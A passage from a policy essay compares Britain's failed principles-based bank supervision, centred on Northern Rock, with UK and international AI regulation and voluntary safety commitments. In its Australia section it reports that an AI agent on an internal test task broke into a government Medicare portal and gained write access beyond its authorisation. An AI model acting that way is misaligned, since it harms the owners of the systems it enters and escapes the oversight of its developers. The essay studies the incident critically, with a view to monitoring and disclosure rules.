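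The same regulator, applying the same Principles, was therefore intrusive about sales and deferential about bank strategy. This is good evidence that broad wording doesn't by itself produce weak supervision. Still, intrusive supervision didn't stop banks from selling payment protection insurance to borrowers who didn't need it or could never claim on it, and the banks later paid more than £38 billion in compensation.

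### How Northern Rock ran out of money

Northern Rock was a mortgage lender in the north-east of England. In 1997 it converted from a building society, a type of lender owned by its savers and borrowers, into a bank with shareholders. Its assets grew from about £16 billion at the end of 1997 to £101 billion at the end of 2006.

Savers could not supply money that quickly, so the bank turned to financial markets. It bundled mortgages and sold bonds backed by the repayments (securitisation), and it borrowed from other institutions, often for less than a year. Retail funds, mostly savers' deposits, fell from 63% of its funding to 22% over the same nine years. Homeowners would take decades to repay their mortgages, but much of the money funding them fell due within months or a few years, so the bank had to keep finding new investors and raise more from them each year.

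Northern Rock could fund itself this way while investors were willing to buy its mortgage bonds. On 9 August 2007, after losses on risky American mortgages, investors largely stopped buying mortgage bonds from any lender, even though Northern Rock's own borrowers were still paying. The bank had arranged few emergency credit lines. It could not sell about £5 billion of bonds it had planned to issue on 17 September, and it asked the Bank of England for help.

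According to the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report*, the BBC broke the news of the request at 8.30 pm on Thursday 13 September, before the authorities had finished arranging the loan, which they announced at seven the next morning. Long queues formed outside branches, and the bank's website collapsed. Savers had reason to worry, because the national deposit insurance scheme covered only the first £2,000 in full and 90% of the next £33,000. They withdrew just over £4.6 billion in a few days, according to the National Audit Office (2009). The queues ended only after the Chancellor announced on 17 September that the government would guarantee the bank's deposits. The government nationalised the bank the following February.

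The queues outside Northern Rock were a late symptom of its failure. Shin (2009), in *Reflections on Northern Rock*, attributes the failure to high leverage, meaning heavy borrowing relative to shareholders' money, together with short-term funding from institutional investors. He does not regard securitisation as an immediate cause. Whichever explanation is right, a supervisor could have seen the danger in the bank's balance sheet long before August 2007.

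### What the supervisors did

The FSA's internal auditors examined its supervision of the bank from January 2005 to August 2007 and published a summary in March 2008. *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) and *FSA's many failings* (Pollock, 2008) reported the main figures.

| | Northern Rock | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| "Close and continuous" meetings in 2007, up to 9 August | 7, of which 5 took place on one day | Average of 43 at the five largest retail banks |
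| Such meetings in 2005 and 2006 | None in 2005, one in 2006 | |
| Interval between full assessments | 3 years | 2 years, as its supervisory team had proposed |
| Risk mitigation programme | None | Every other high-impact firm had one |
| Staff in the department overseeing big banks | 20 fewer after four years | Workload had grown |

An internal panel made the decision to wait three years in February 2006. The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008) describes the decision as placing Northern Rock under the lightest supervision available. The FSA did not require supervisors to give such panels any developed financial analysis. If supervisors had provided it, the panel might have noticed that Northern Rock planned to grow fast on market funding while comparable banks relied much more on savers.

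Until June 2006, a department that mainly dealt with insurance companies supervised the bank. The bank then passed to a team whose only other major firm was an insurance group. It joined other deposit-takers in February 2007, when its business model was already well established. Supervisors failed to keep formal records of important meetings or to enter the bank's growing risks in the database that might have alerted senior staff. Pollock adds that the FSA had assumed the Bank of England would never let a bank run out of cash.

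In January 2008 the House of Commons Treasury Committee put most of the blame on Northern Rock's directors for a "reckless business model". It also concluded that the FSA had "systematically failed in its regulatory duty" to ensure that the bank did not threaten the financial system as a whole.

The FSA accepted most of the criticism of its staff's work but none of the criticism of its regulatory philosophy. In its response, published by Mondo Visione as *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*, the FSA placed the case at the "extreme end" of the firms that the auditors had reviewed. The board reaffirmed its support for principles-based regulation and doubted that acceptable supervision would have changed the outcome.

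That doubt is reasonable for the summer of 2007, when the bank could no longer replace its funding. It is much less convincing for 2005 or 2006, when supervisors could have pressed the bank to grow more slowly or pay for more emergency credit. But emergency credit alone might only have delayed its funding crisis. The American lender Countrywide drew $11.5 billion from its credit lines in August 2007 and still had to sell itself to Bank of America a few months later.

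### The Turner Review and intensive supervision

Within a year much larger banks had failed, and the FSA could no longer treat Northern Rock as an exception. According to the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis* (2009), Turner told MPs that the FSA had carried out its approach badly with Northern Rock, but that with HBOS, a bigger lender that the government had to rescue, it had competently carried out a mistaken approach. He quoted an FSA board member who thought that perfect supervision of Northern Rock under the old system would have made "almost no difference" to the crisis.

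According to the FSA's review, supervisors mistakenly believed that markets usually correct themselves and that managers judge their own firm's risks better than a regulator can. They therefore focused on individual firms and missed risks that many banks were building up together. They examined banks' procedures more than their strategies. They also devoted much of their expertise to introducing Basel II, a detailed international agreement on how much capital banks must hold, and too little to liquidity, a bank's ability to meet payments as they fall due.

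The FSA took the same approach to vetting senior staff. It checked whether candidates were honest and left firms to decide whether they were competent. It refused four of roughly 51,700 applications from December 2001, although another 75 candidates withdrew after adverse information led to an investigation. After it began interviewing candidates for the most influential posts, it rejected 25 in 332 interviews between October 2008 and January 2010.

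Turner also blamed ministers and opposition politicians, who he said had pressed the FSA before the crisis to regulate even more lightly. Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, imagined banks telling a regulator that tried to restrain them that they had cleverer risk experts and a decade of large profits, and that it could not prove the risks would end badly. The committee found this account plausible but didn't accept it as an excuse, because Parliament had made the FSA independent so that it could take unpopular decisions.

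The FSA called its new approach "intensive supervision". Hector Sants, who had succeeded Tiner as chief executive, said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". The FSA planned to hire 280 more staff and to assess important firms at least every two years. Supervisors would question business models and demand more capital where a strategy looked dangerous. Total fines rose by 53% in 2009–10.

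Yet all eleven Principles stayed in force. The FSA changed the number of supervisors, the questions they asked and how willing they were to doubt the answers. It is hard to know whether these changes would have prevented another crisis. Bradford & Bingley, another mortgage lender, often reported to the FSA daily after October 2007 and still failed in September 2008, but its funding was already in trouble when the daily reporting began. The government abolished the FSA in 2013, and both of its main successors kept binding high-level principles of their own.

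### Black's account of the failure

Julia Black, a legal scholar at the London School of Economics who studied the FSA's approach before and during the crisis, argues that "principles-based regulation" refers to four different types of regulation, based on two distinctions. The first is whether principles appear in the rulebook (formal) or the regulator works in a style associated with principles, whatever the rulebook looks like (substantive). The second is whether the relationship is between a regulator and a firm (dyadic) or among many regulators and other bodies (polycentric).

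| | Regulator and firm | Network of regulators and other bodies |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal** | The eleven Principles in the FSA's rulebook | International principles on bankers' pay, which national regulators were to apply |
| **Substantive** | Supervisors judging with a firm whether it treats customers fairly | Regulators reviewing how well other countries carry out international codes |

The formal and substantive types can each exist without the other. A regulator can apply broad principles as mechanically as a checklist, or apply detailed rules flexibly. British Columbia's securities regulator, for instance, adopted a principles-based style after the province failed to bring a principles-based law into force.

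In substantive principles-based regulation, regulators and firms discuss what a principle means in practice. The regulator judges results and responds to honest mistakes differently from deliberate evasion, as Ayres and Braithwaite recommended. It also gives firms more responsibility for working out how to comply, and deliberately relies on their internal controls. Some reliance is unavoidable under any kind of rule, because inspectors can't be everywhere, but the FSA built its system around that reliance.

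That reliance failed because many of the controls were poor. Risk and compliance staff at large banks were relatively badly paid, and the people making the money often ignored them. The FSA tended to accept big firms' descriptions of themselves. In Black's view, principles-based regulation depends on extensive trust, and the crisis destroyed that trust.

She had seen the weakness coming. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, identified seven paradoxes, written before the worst of the crisis:

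- **Interpretation:** a principle may make a firm's responsibilities clearer to some people and harder for others, particularly lawyers, to pin down.
- **Communication:** it expresses the purpose of a requirement, but can still hinder communication between regulator and firm.
- **Compliance:** firms are free to innovate, but may act very cautiously because they don't know what the regulator will accept.
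- **Enforcement:** regulators gain flexibility, but may not use it without political support.
- **Internal management:** compliance departments gain a larger role, which overwhelms them unless they are already strong.
- **Ethics:** principles can encourage an ethical culture, but firms may respond by calculating which risks of non-compliance are worth taking.
- **Trust:** the approach can build trust between regulator and firm, but cannot work unless some trust already exists.

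The FSA's record closely fits the paradoxes of enforcement, internal management and trust. As Black pointed out, detailed rules don't necessarily avoid these paradoxes either. For example, a bank can mislead an inspector who uses a checklist.

Her account is harder to test than it looks. She suggests that the FSA may have failed because it was "not principles based enough", since it never applied the demanding style of Treating Customers Fairly to the financial strength of banks. This argument has some merit, but a defender of almost any failed policy can say that nobody tried it properly. Comparing the FSA with regulators in other countries is a better test.

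### Voluntary supervision on Wall Street

The Consolidated Supervised Entities programme, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set up in 2004, was closer to a voluntary commitment. Five investment banks joined: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. The SEC already had authority over their brokerages, but it had no legal power to make the parent companies accept supervision. The banks agreed to it because membership let them use their own risk models to calculate how much capital their brokerages needed, and because it satisfied a European Union demand that someone supervise each group as a whole.

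By late September 2008 Bear Stearns had collapsed into a forced sale, Lehman was bankrupt and Merrill had agreed to a takeover. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies supervised by the Federal Reserve. On 26 September the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme and said the previous six months had made it clear that "voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that the SEC had never had a strong mandate, because the banks could withdraw whenever they liked.

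The SEC's inspector general had just published an investigation of Bear Stearns that partly supports him. SEC staff had noticed the bank's high leverage and its concentration in mortgage securities but hadn't made it reduce either. A supervisor whose authority depends on a bank's consent has a reason to avoid conflict with it. But the investigation also found that Bear Stearns was meeting the programme's capital and liquidity standards when it collapsed, so it would have passed even if Congress had made them compulsory.

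Compulsory federal supervision did not save Washington Mutual, a savings bank that failed the day before Cox's announcement. Cox also had a motive to blame his agency's lack of powers rather than its use of the powers it had. The episode is persuasive evidence that a supervisor is weaker when banks can opt out, but it gives little reason to think that compulsory supervision alone would have saved the five banks.

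### Detailed rules, Canada and Australia

If principles-based regulation caused the British failures, countries with detailed rules should have done better. The FSA's review compared supervision in Britain, the United States, Spain and Canada. The table adds Australia and what later happened to Spain.

| Country | Style of bank supervision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Principles, with relatively few supervisors | Several large banks failed or needed rescue |
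| United States | Intensive and more rule-based | Many failures and rescues |
| Spain | Intensive and more rule-based | Little affected by early 2009, but needed a European rescue for its banks in 2012 |
| Canada | Similar to the UK, with a low ratio of supervisors to banks | No major bank failed |
| Australia | Principles-based standards, with close supervision | No major bank failed |

The American case is the strongest evidence against the idea that rules would have solved the problem. More than 30 examiners from a single federal agency worked inside a bank of Citibank's size, some of them checking individual loan files, and other agencies sent staff too. Even after its expansion, the FSA expected to assign 10 to 20 people to a major bank, none permanently on site. Despite the closer American supervision, Citigroup needed a government rescue in November 2008. The FSA concluded that neither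 style of supervision was clearly associated with success.

Firm numerical limits within a flexible system probably contributed to Canada's better results. Canada capped banks' leverage and required homebuyers who put down less than 20% of the price to take out mortgage insurance. Risky "subprime" loans made up about 2.5% of the Canadian mortgage market, compared with around 20% of new American mortgages at their peak in 2006.

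Australia's regulator also wrote broad standards, but it had become more demanding after a large insurer, HIH, collapsed in 2001. Australia's four big banks earned steady profits from lending at home and had less reason to buy exotic American securities. Banks in both countries still received government help. The Australian government guaranteed its banks' borrowing from October 2008, and the Canadian government bought insured mortgages from its banks to supply them with cash.

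Five countries are too few to separate the effect of supervision from the effects of mortgage markets, bank profits and government help. They do rule out the simplest claims, because a country could fare relatively well under principles-based regulation or disastrously under detailed rules.

### Capital rules, funding limits and supervision

The case of Northern Rock suggests that the content of a rule matters more than its precision. In June 2007 the FSA approved the bank's use of its own models under Basel II, the most technical body of rules the FSA had. The models rated the bank's mortgages as low-risk, so its required capital fell, and in July it announced a 30% increase in its interim dividend. Less than two months later it needed emergency support. Basel II included detailed calculations of loan losses but no numerical standard for how quickly a bank could lose its funding. The Treasury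 Committee thought the Basel rules had arguably made the crisis worse by distracting leading experts.

A much cruder rule would have stopped Northern Rock's retail funding from falling to 22%. By law, British building societies must raise at least half of their funds from their members, and this limit would have applied to Northern Rock if it had remained a building society. Building societies and converted banks had the same regulator and sold similar mortgages, so comparing them is more informative than comparing countries. The comparison is still imperfect because ambitious managers may have been the keenest to convert. The limit also did not protect societies from every kind of mistake. Dunfermline Building Society, for example, failed in 2009 after losses on commercial property loans and other investments.

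The contrast between Principle 4 and the building society limit is the best evidence in the British record against relying on principles alone. Principle 4 required "adequate" resources, so a supervisor who wanted Northern Rock to change course had to decide that its funding was inadequate and defend that judgement to a profitable bank during a boom. A supervisor enforcing the building society limit only had to do a calculation. For much the same reason, the House of Commons Treasury Committee wanted regulators to have some automatic tools that would slow a boom without requiring them to prove harm first.

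Light supervision explains why nobody challenged Northern Rock, but not why closely watched banks also failed. Royal Bank of Scotland's former chairman told MPs that the FSA's supervision of his bank had been "close and continuous", yet the government still had to rescue it. The lack of limits on leverage and liquidity explains more of the wider crisis, together with cheap credit and a worldwide belief that new financial products had spread risk safely. The Principles' broad wording probably explains the least, though it did let supervisors avoid a confrontation that a fixed limit would have forced.

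### From banks to frontier developers

The UK's AI strategy is much weaker than the FSA regime that failed. The FSA could license firms, demand information and impose fines, and its Principles bound firms directly. The five AI principles in the 2023 white paper are of Black's formal, polycentric type. Ministers addressed them to other regulators, who had no duty to apply them. The FSA did not restrain a fast-growing bank even with its powers, so principles that no supervisor enforces are unlikely to stop a developer from releasing a profitable model.

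Officials overseeing AI could easily repeat the FSA's habit of checking procedures. They can confirm that a developer has a safety framework and a named person in charge of it without judging whether the framework would stop a dangerous release. This could happen under a binding statute as easily as under a voluntary commitment. Supervision can also create false comfort. The economist Andrew Lilico warned the Treasury Committee about "regulatory badging", in which investors stop checking a bank because they assume the regulator has done it for them. Customers might treat a safety institute's tests in the same way, which is a good reason for the UK government's refusal to let its institute declare any system safe.

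Britain's fear of losing financial business to New York also closely resembles Jonathan Reynolds's worry that compulsory testing could make the country lose access to the best models. The government's position is weaker now because most frontier developers are based abroad, whereas the big banks had offices, staff and licences in London that the FSA could act against.

The building society limit would be hard to copy for AI. Parliament could choose a safe share of retail funding because bankers had long experience of what happens when lenders withdraw their money. Nobody has comparable experience with frontier models, so AI regulators may have to rely on judgement for longer than bank regulators did. The quality of their staff and their access to information would therefore matter more.

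AI regulators would have an advantage over the FSA, which overlooked Northern Rock partly because it had thousands of firms to watch and concentrated on the largest banks. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a government could assign a dedicated team to each, if the developers or the law gave it access. But the Chancellor was able to stop the run on Northern Rock in 2007 by promising public money, and governments would have no such remedy after the release of a dangerous open-weight model.

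## What sector regulators did with national AI principles

The UK's AI white paper left regulators to put its five principles into effect, and in 2024 ministers asked a group of them, including the Financial Conduct Authority, to explain how they would do so. These regulators could bind a frontier developer only where their existing powers covered it. Regulators have since done a fair amount about AI, some of it involving the largest developers, but nearly all of it relied on existing statutes and very little concerned dangerous capabilities.

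### The approaches that regulators published

In February 2024 the UK government asked a number of regulators to publish their strategic approach to AI by 30 April. It also issued guidance on the principles and promised £10 million to improve regulators' AI expertise. The law firm Pinsent Masons counted 13 regulators that published before the deadline. An even split would have given each of them about £770,000, and a House of Commons committee soon called the total clearly insufficient.

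The table covers the five regulators whose work bears most on AI companies.

| Regulator | Main content of its 2024 response | Law behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), data protection | Data protection law already contains similar principles | UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), Data Protection Act 2018 |
| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Six principles for AI markets, and scrutiny of partnerships between developers and big technology firms | Competition, merger and consumer law |
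| Ofcom, communications | Work on synthetic media, personalised content and network security | Online Safety Act 2023, communications law |
| FCA, finance | A match between each AI principle and existing financial rules | Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | Stricter risk classes for some medical software, and a trial scheme for AI devices | Medical Devices Regulations 2002 |

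Most of the responses explained how existing law already covered the principles. According to Ashfords' *The ICO's strategic approach to regulating AI*, the ICO recommended no new legislation on AI risks and wanted ministers to empower existing regulators instead. The FCA pointed to rules including the Principles for Businesses, which it had inherited from the FSA. A bank must therefore use an AI model with due skill and care, but the company that trained the model usually needs no FCA permission.

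The CMA paid more attention to the developers. *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models* (Almond and Hayter, 2025) describes its 2023 and April 2024 reviews of foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. The reviews produced six further non-binding principles on matters such as access, choice and fair dealing. The CMA also examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Google's and Amazon's investments in Anthropic. By March 2025 it had concluded that none of the three qualified for investigation under merger law.

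Competition policy can also conflict with safety. A competition regulator has good reason to welcome open-weight models because they give customers more choice, even if they are harder to control.

### How much credit the principles deserve

The government's 2024 response gave two examples of regulators already acting in line with its approach: the CMA's review and the ICO's updated guidance on AI. But the ICO had published that guidance on 15 March 2023, two weeks before the white paper. The CMA's review is more likely to have been influenced by the white paper, since it began in May 2023 and the CMA linked the two. However, the sudden success of ChatGPT would probably have prompted some inquiry into the market anyway.

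Official guidance, notices and decisions are good evidence of what a regulator did, when, and under which power, but weaker evidence of results. Regulators settle some matters in private, so the published record can miss their influence. It can also exaggerate that influence when a regulator reports its own success. For example, the ICO's *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026) credits the regulator with changes to generative AI products from Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, and predicts that 18 million people will benefit. That figure is an estimate of everyone in the UK who uses AI, so it is a poor measure of how many people the changes helped.

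The legal power a regulator cites is a more reliable guide to why it acted than any mention of the AI principles. In the main cases against AI products, the ICO relied on data protection law and Ofcom on the Online Safety Act, and both would very probably have acted without the white paper. The principles may still have given regulators a common vocabulary and a reason to coordinate. Four regulators, including the ICO and the CMA, launched a joint advice service for businesses developing AI products.

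### Data protection and the training of models

The clearest effect on a training decision came in June 2024, when Meta paused a plan to train its models on public posts by adult UK users of Facebook and Instagram after the ICO raised concerns. Meta resumed in September with a simpler way for users to object. Ireland's data protection regulator had pressed Meta over the same plan in the European Union, so the pause can't be credited to the ICO alone. The dispute was about whose posts Meta could use and did not affect whether Meta tested the resulting model for dangerous capabilities.

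The ICO then set up a programme to supervise developers of foundation models. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO chose 11 companies in 2025, based on their risk of breaking the rules, their UK market share and their use of higher-risk training data. In October 2026 the ICO announced that ten of them had made or promised changes: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. It had paused its work with the eleventh, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into xAI's Grok chatbot.

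*Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ICO expects a developer that trains on personal data to identify a lawful basis, be meaningfully transparent, let people exercise their rights and show that its safeguards materially reduce risk. These are broad principles too, but the ICO can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for serious breaches of data protection law.

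This programme is probably the closest a UK regulator has come to supervising frontier developers as a group. It includes DeepSeek, a Chinese company, which suggests that a regulator can obtain at least a promise from a company based abroad. But the ICO's announcement mixed completed changes with commitments, and the ICO is still checking whether the companies deliver.

In theory the ICO could go much further, but DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) reports that the regulator acknowledges current training practices make compliance technically difficult and is raising the limits of the law with ministers. One difficulty concerns "special category" data, such as information about health or religion. Jameson explains in *Mind the gap* that the broad collection of training data is likely to include some of this data, but none of the conditions for using it under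 the EU's equivalent law fits model development neatly.

A very strict reading of data protection law could threaten the training of almost any large model. The ICO's preference for negotiation is understandable, because stopping the industry over its data collection would be drastic. Stopping it would also be a poorly targeted response to frontier risk, since a model trained on lawful data could still help someone plan a cyberattack.

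Ministers have encouraged the ICO to support growth. In January 2026, the technology and business secretaries wrote to request a plan for "safe AI-powered innovation" (ICO, 2026). The ICO replied in May that it would develop a code of practice on AI and guidance on AI agents. The code will be statutory, so it may eventually give some of the white paper's ideas more weight within data protection.

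### Snapchat's My AI

The ICO's investigation of Snap shows what a sector regulator can do when a company builds a product on another company's frontier model. Snap launched My AI, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology, in its Snapchat messaging app in February 2023 and opened it to all UK users on 19 April. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) explains that Snap passed each question to OpenAI along with earlier questions and details such as whether the user's stated age was between 13 and 17.

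Article 35 of the UK GDPR requires a company to assess the impact of high-risk data processing before it begins. When the ICO informally asked for Snap's assessment, Snap called it a "live document" and preferred not to share it. The ICO then used its legal power to demand information.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 May 2023 | The ICO formally demands every version of the assessment |
| 5 June 2023 | Snap supplies four versions without redactions |
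| 23 June 2023 | The ICO tells Snap that it is under investigation |
| 6 October 2023 | The ICO provisionally finds breaches of Articles 35 and 36, and proposes to stop Snap processing UK users' data for My AI until it produces an adequate assessment |
| 22 November 2023 | Snap submits a fifth, much more detailed version |
| 21 May 2024 | The ICO accepts the fifth version and closes the case without an enforcement notice |

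The threat of an order seems to have worked, since Snap produced an acceptable assessment within seven weeks of the provisional finding. The new version examined the risks to teenagers specifically and explained how Snap's measures would reduce them. The ICO also dropped its provisional finding under Article 36, on consulting the regulator in advance. It accepted Snap's explanation that earlier versions had recorded a high remaining risk to teenagers by mistake.

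Still, My AI had been available for almost nine months before Snap had an assessment that satisfied the ICO, and Snap paid no fine. The case improved how Snap assessed risk, but the ICO made no finding on Snap's wider handling of data.

The case also did not cover OpenAI or how it trained and tested its models. The ICO decided that Snap was the sole "controller" of the personal data in My AI, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. That made Snap answerable for the product, much like the accountancy firm in the government's fictional example.

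### Grok and the Online Safety Act

Ofcom could reach a developer more directly in January 2026, when people used xAI's Grok to create sexualised images of real people, including children. Grok had an account on the social network X, where users could post the images. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later under the Online Safety Act, which requires social networks to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content.

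Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) gives the maximum fine as £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. If a comparable fine applied to unsafe releases, the developer in the earlier example, with annual revenue of $50 billion, could be fined up to $5 billion. Delaying its release at a cost of $500 million would then be cheaper if the developer put the chance of detection above about 10%.

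Ofcom sent legally binding requests for information to X. According to Digital Policy Alert, it also announced a "behavioural audit" in which its researchers would examine X and Grok through their own accounts. This is a rare case of a UK sector regulator testing a frontier developer's product, although the tests came after release.

By 14 October the investigation had produced no findings about Grok. Ofcom had discovered that some accounts could see pornography on X without an age check, but it said this fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed the fault immediately, and Ofcom then narrowed the case to illegal content and related complaints. Earlier in the year, while regulators in several jurisdictions were pressing it, X had said that it had introduced measures to deal with the images.

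The investigation also exposed a gap in the law. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act doesn't cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it may not cover all of its output. The same developer's technology could produce the same picture on X and on the standalone Grok service, but Ofcom's power depended on whether users could share it there. Ofcom could therefore investigate illegal images that spread on X, but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone service.

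The ICO opened its own investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. It covers Grok's development as well as its deployment, including whether xAI built in safeguards against harmful images that use personal data. An adverse finding could affect how xAI designs its models. Stan reported in October that the case was still under way.

### Why dangerous capabilities fall outside every remit

Suppose a developer's own tests suggest that its next model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The ICO could act if the developer had misused personal data, but the dangerous capability would not itself breach data protection law. Ofcom's online safety powers would apply once the model was part of a regulated service. The MHRA regulates software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, which usually excludes general-purpose chatbots. The CMA could act only on a competition or consumer protection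 problem. None of these regulators could order the developer to delay the release because the model was too dangerous.

Financial law comes somewhat closer to regulating suppliers. The Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten financial stability, and financial regulators can then set requirements for its services to banks. The Treasury had not designated any companies by January 2026. Even if it designated an AI developer, the requirements would mainly protect banks from disruption and would not give the FCA general authority over what the developer trained.

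The existing regulators could not fill this gap even with more money or enthusiasm. A regulator that used data protection law to block a model over biological risk would invite a court challenge and probably lose. The AI consultant Louise McCormack makes a related point in Computer Weekly's *The AI regulation gap*, where she says general-purpose AI "does not respect the boundaries of traditional regulators". She is concerned that faults such as bias appear wherever companies use a model, so each regulator sees only part of the problem.

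### The case for relying on existing regulators

Defenders of the UK approach argue that it costs businesses less. A medical software company already deals with the MHRA, and a separate AI regulator might ask it for much of the same evidence. Fraser Raleigh, a public affairs executive, told Computer Weekly that the regime had not held back adoption and innovation, mainly because ministers had worked through existing regulators. His opinion is informed, but it doesn't establish what adoption would have been under a statute. Mark Pestridge of the data centre company Telehouse told the same outlet that many boards were pausing large projects until they understood how UK, EU and US rules would differ. Avoiding a new law may therefore reduce compliance costs but add costs from uncertainty.

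Existing regulators can also start quickly. Ofcom took a week to move from its first contact with X to a formal investigation, whereas the EU needed more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law. The advantage is smaller when it comes to reaching decisions, since Ofcom had reached none on X nine months later.

The best argument for relying on sector regulators is that most harm from AI arises from how it is used. The risks to Snap's young users and to the people in Grok's images depended heavily on how companies had deployed the models. Regulators with experience of children's data or online abuse were well placed to understand those risks, and a general AI regulator might have done no better in either case.

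The case for sector regulators covers ordinary harms, but it doesn't justify having no authority over frontier models. Petr Baudis, co-founder of the software company Rossum, told Computer Weekly that existing regulators could manage sector-specific concerns for now if governments clearly separated those concerns from "society-wide risks" that need central action. Large-scale misuse and loss of control would be obvious candidates for central action. A developer can also cause harm before anyone uses its model, as Australia discovered in 2026.

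### Japan, Canada and Australia

Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The law lets the government study cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and then give companies guidance, but it sets no penalties for ignoring that guidance. In October 2025 officials asked OpenAI to avoid infringing copyright after its video tool Sora 2 produced clips resembling Japanese animation, and in January 2026 they asked X to improve Grok's safeguards.

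Both companies announced changes, but neither is good evidence that the Japanese law worked. OpenAI had promised copyright holders more control before Japan's request became public. X was facing investigations elsewhere, including Ofcom's, with much larger legal consequences. Japan could benefit from those consequences without legislating for them. That may be a sensible strategy for a middle power (a country with some influence over AI policy that isn't home to most frontier developers), but it works only while other governments are willing to enforce their laws.

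Canada introduced a voluntary code for advanced generative AI in September 2023, as a stopgap until Parliament passed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. That bill lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament, leaving the temporary code in place. The code's terms are demanding, and include a commitment by developers of publicly available systems to arrange outside audits before release. But its first signatories were mainly Canadian organisations, such as the developer Cohere and the telecoms company Telus, and did not include OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

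Political pressure had a more visible effect on OpenAI in Canada than the voluntary code did. In February 2026, the country's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned the company after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier without telling the police. OpenAI then promised to change how it decides when to refer users to the police. The promise followed the shooting and intense publicity, so it is weak evidence of what a voluntary code can achieve without such pressure.

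In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including testing and risk management, and suggested applying them to advanced general-purpose models. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, it dropped mandatory guardrails and relied on existing laws and regulators.

Nine months later the government revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, reports that OpenAI had assigned the agent to find figures on medicines spending as part of an internal test. The agent gained the ability to write files to the server, but the government found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

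The agent entered the portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a general public inbox. No Australian business or agency had deployed the agent, so sector regulators had no user to supervise. Australia's privacy law requires the organisation holding the data to report a serious breach. In this case that organisation was the victim, but OpenAI held almost all the evidence.

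OpenAI apologised on 29 September and promised to work with Australia on practical approaches to such incidents (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the company later admitted to an inquiry that its initial responses "fell short". The inquiry's public questioning of OpenAI was a much weaker measure than restoring the mandatory guardrails would be. The government's own handling was imperfect too, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) found delays in the emails and texts of Australian officials.

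The abandoned guardrails might not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI was testing the agent internally, not supplying it to Australian customers. Stone argues for a legal duty to disclose such incidents, which would address the problem more directly. With a 72-hour deadline like New York's, OpenAI would have had to notify Australia by 14 August, 27 days earlier than it did. That would still have left a 57-day delay, 54 days of which passed because OpenAI had not noticed what its agent was doing. Shortening that period would require better monitoring of agents during internal tests, which no Australian privacy or health regulator oversees.

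## Scorecards of AI companies' voluntary commitments

OpenAI publicly promised to test its models for dangerous abilities years before its agent broke into the Medicare portal. Most of its main competitors have made similar promises, and several groups of researchers have graded how well companies keep them. These scorecards are the most systematic evidence on voluntary commitments, although they mostly record what companies publish.

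### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September, including Cohere, IBM and Nvidia, and Apple followed in July 2024. Each company made eight promises:

- to "red-team" its models, meaning to have insiders and outside experts probe them for dangerous behaviour
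- to share information about risks with governments and other companies
- to protect unreleased model weights, or trained parameters
- to reward outsiders who report flaws
- to make AI-generated audio and images identifiable
- to publish what its models can do, what they can't do and how people should use them
- to research risks to society
- to help address society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer.

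The first seven companies limited these promises to models more powerful than any already released, so a model that only matched OpenAI's GPT-4 was not covered. Each company that signed in September applied them to any model more powerful than its own best.

Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the companies hadn't said how red-teaming results would affect release decisions. A company could find something alarming, release the model anyway and still have kept its promise to test. The companies also promised to release model weights "only when intended", without saying what should guide that intention.

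### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute puts the eventual total at 20. AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows the companies repeating all eight White House promises in a single paragraph. They went further by also promising to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025.

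Each company would set thresholds in its framework at which a severe risk became intolerable, and explain how it would keep risks below them. "In the extreme", it would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below the thresholds. This promise covers decisions on training and release, the deepest level of effect. But each company chose its own thresholds and could revise its approach later if it published its reasons.

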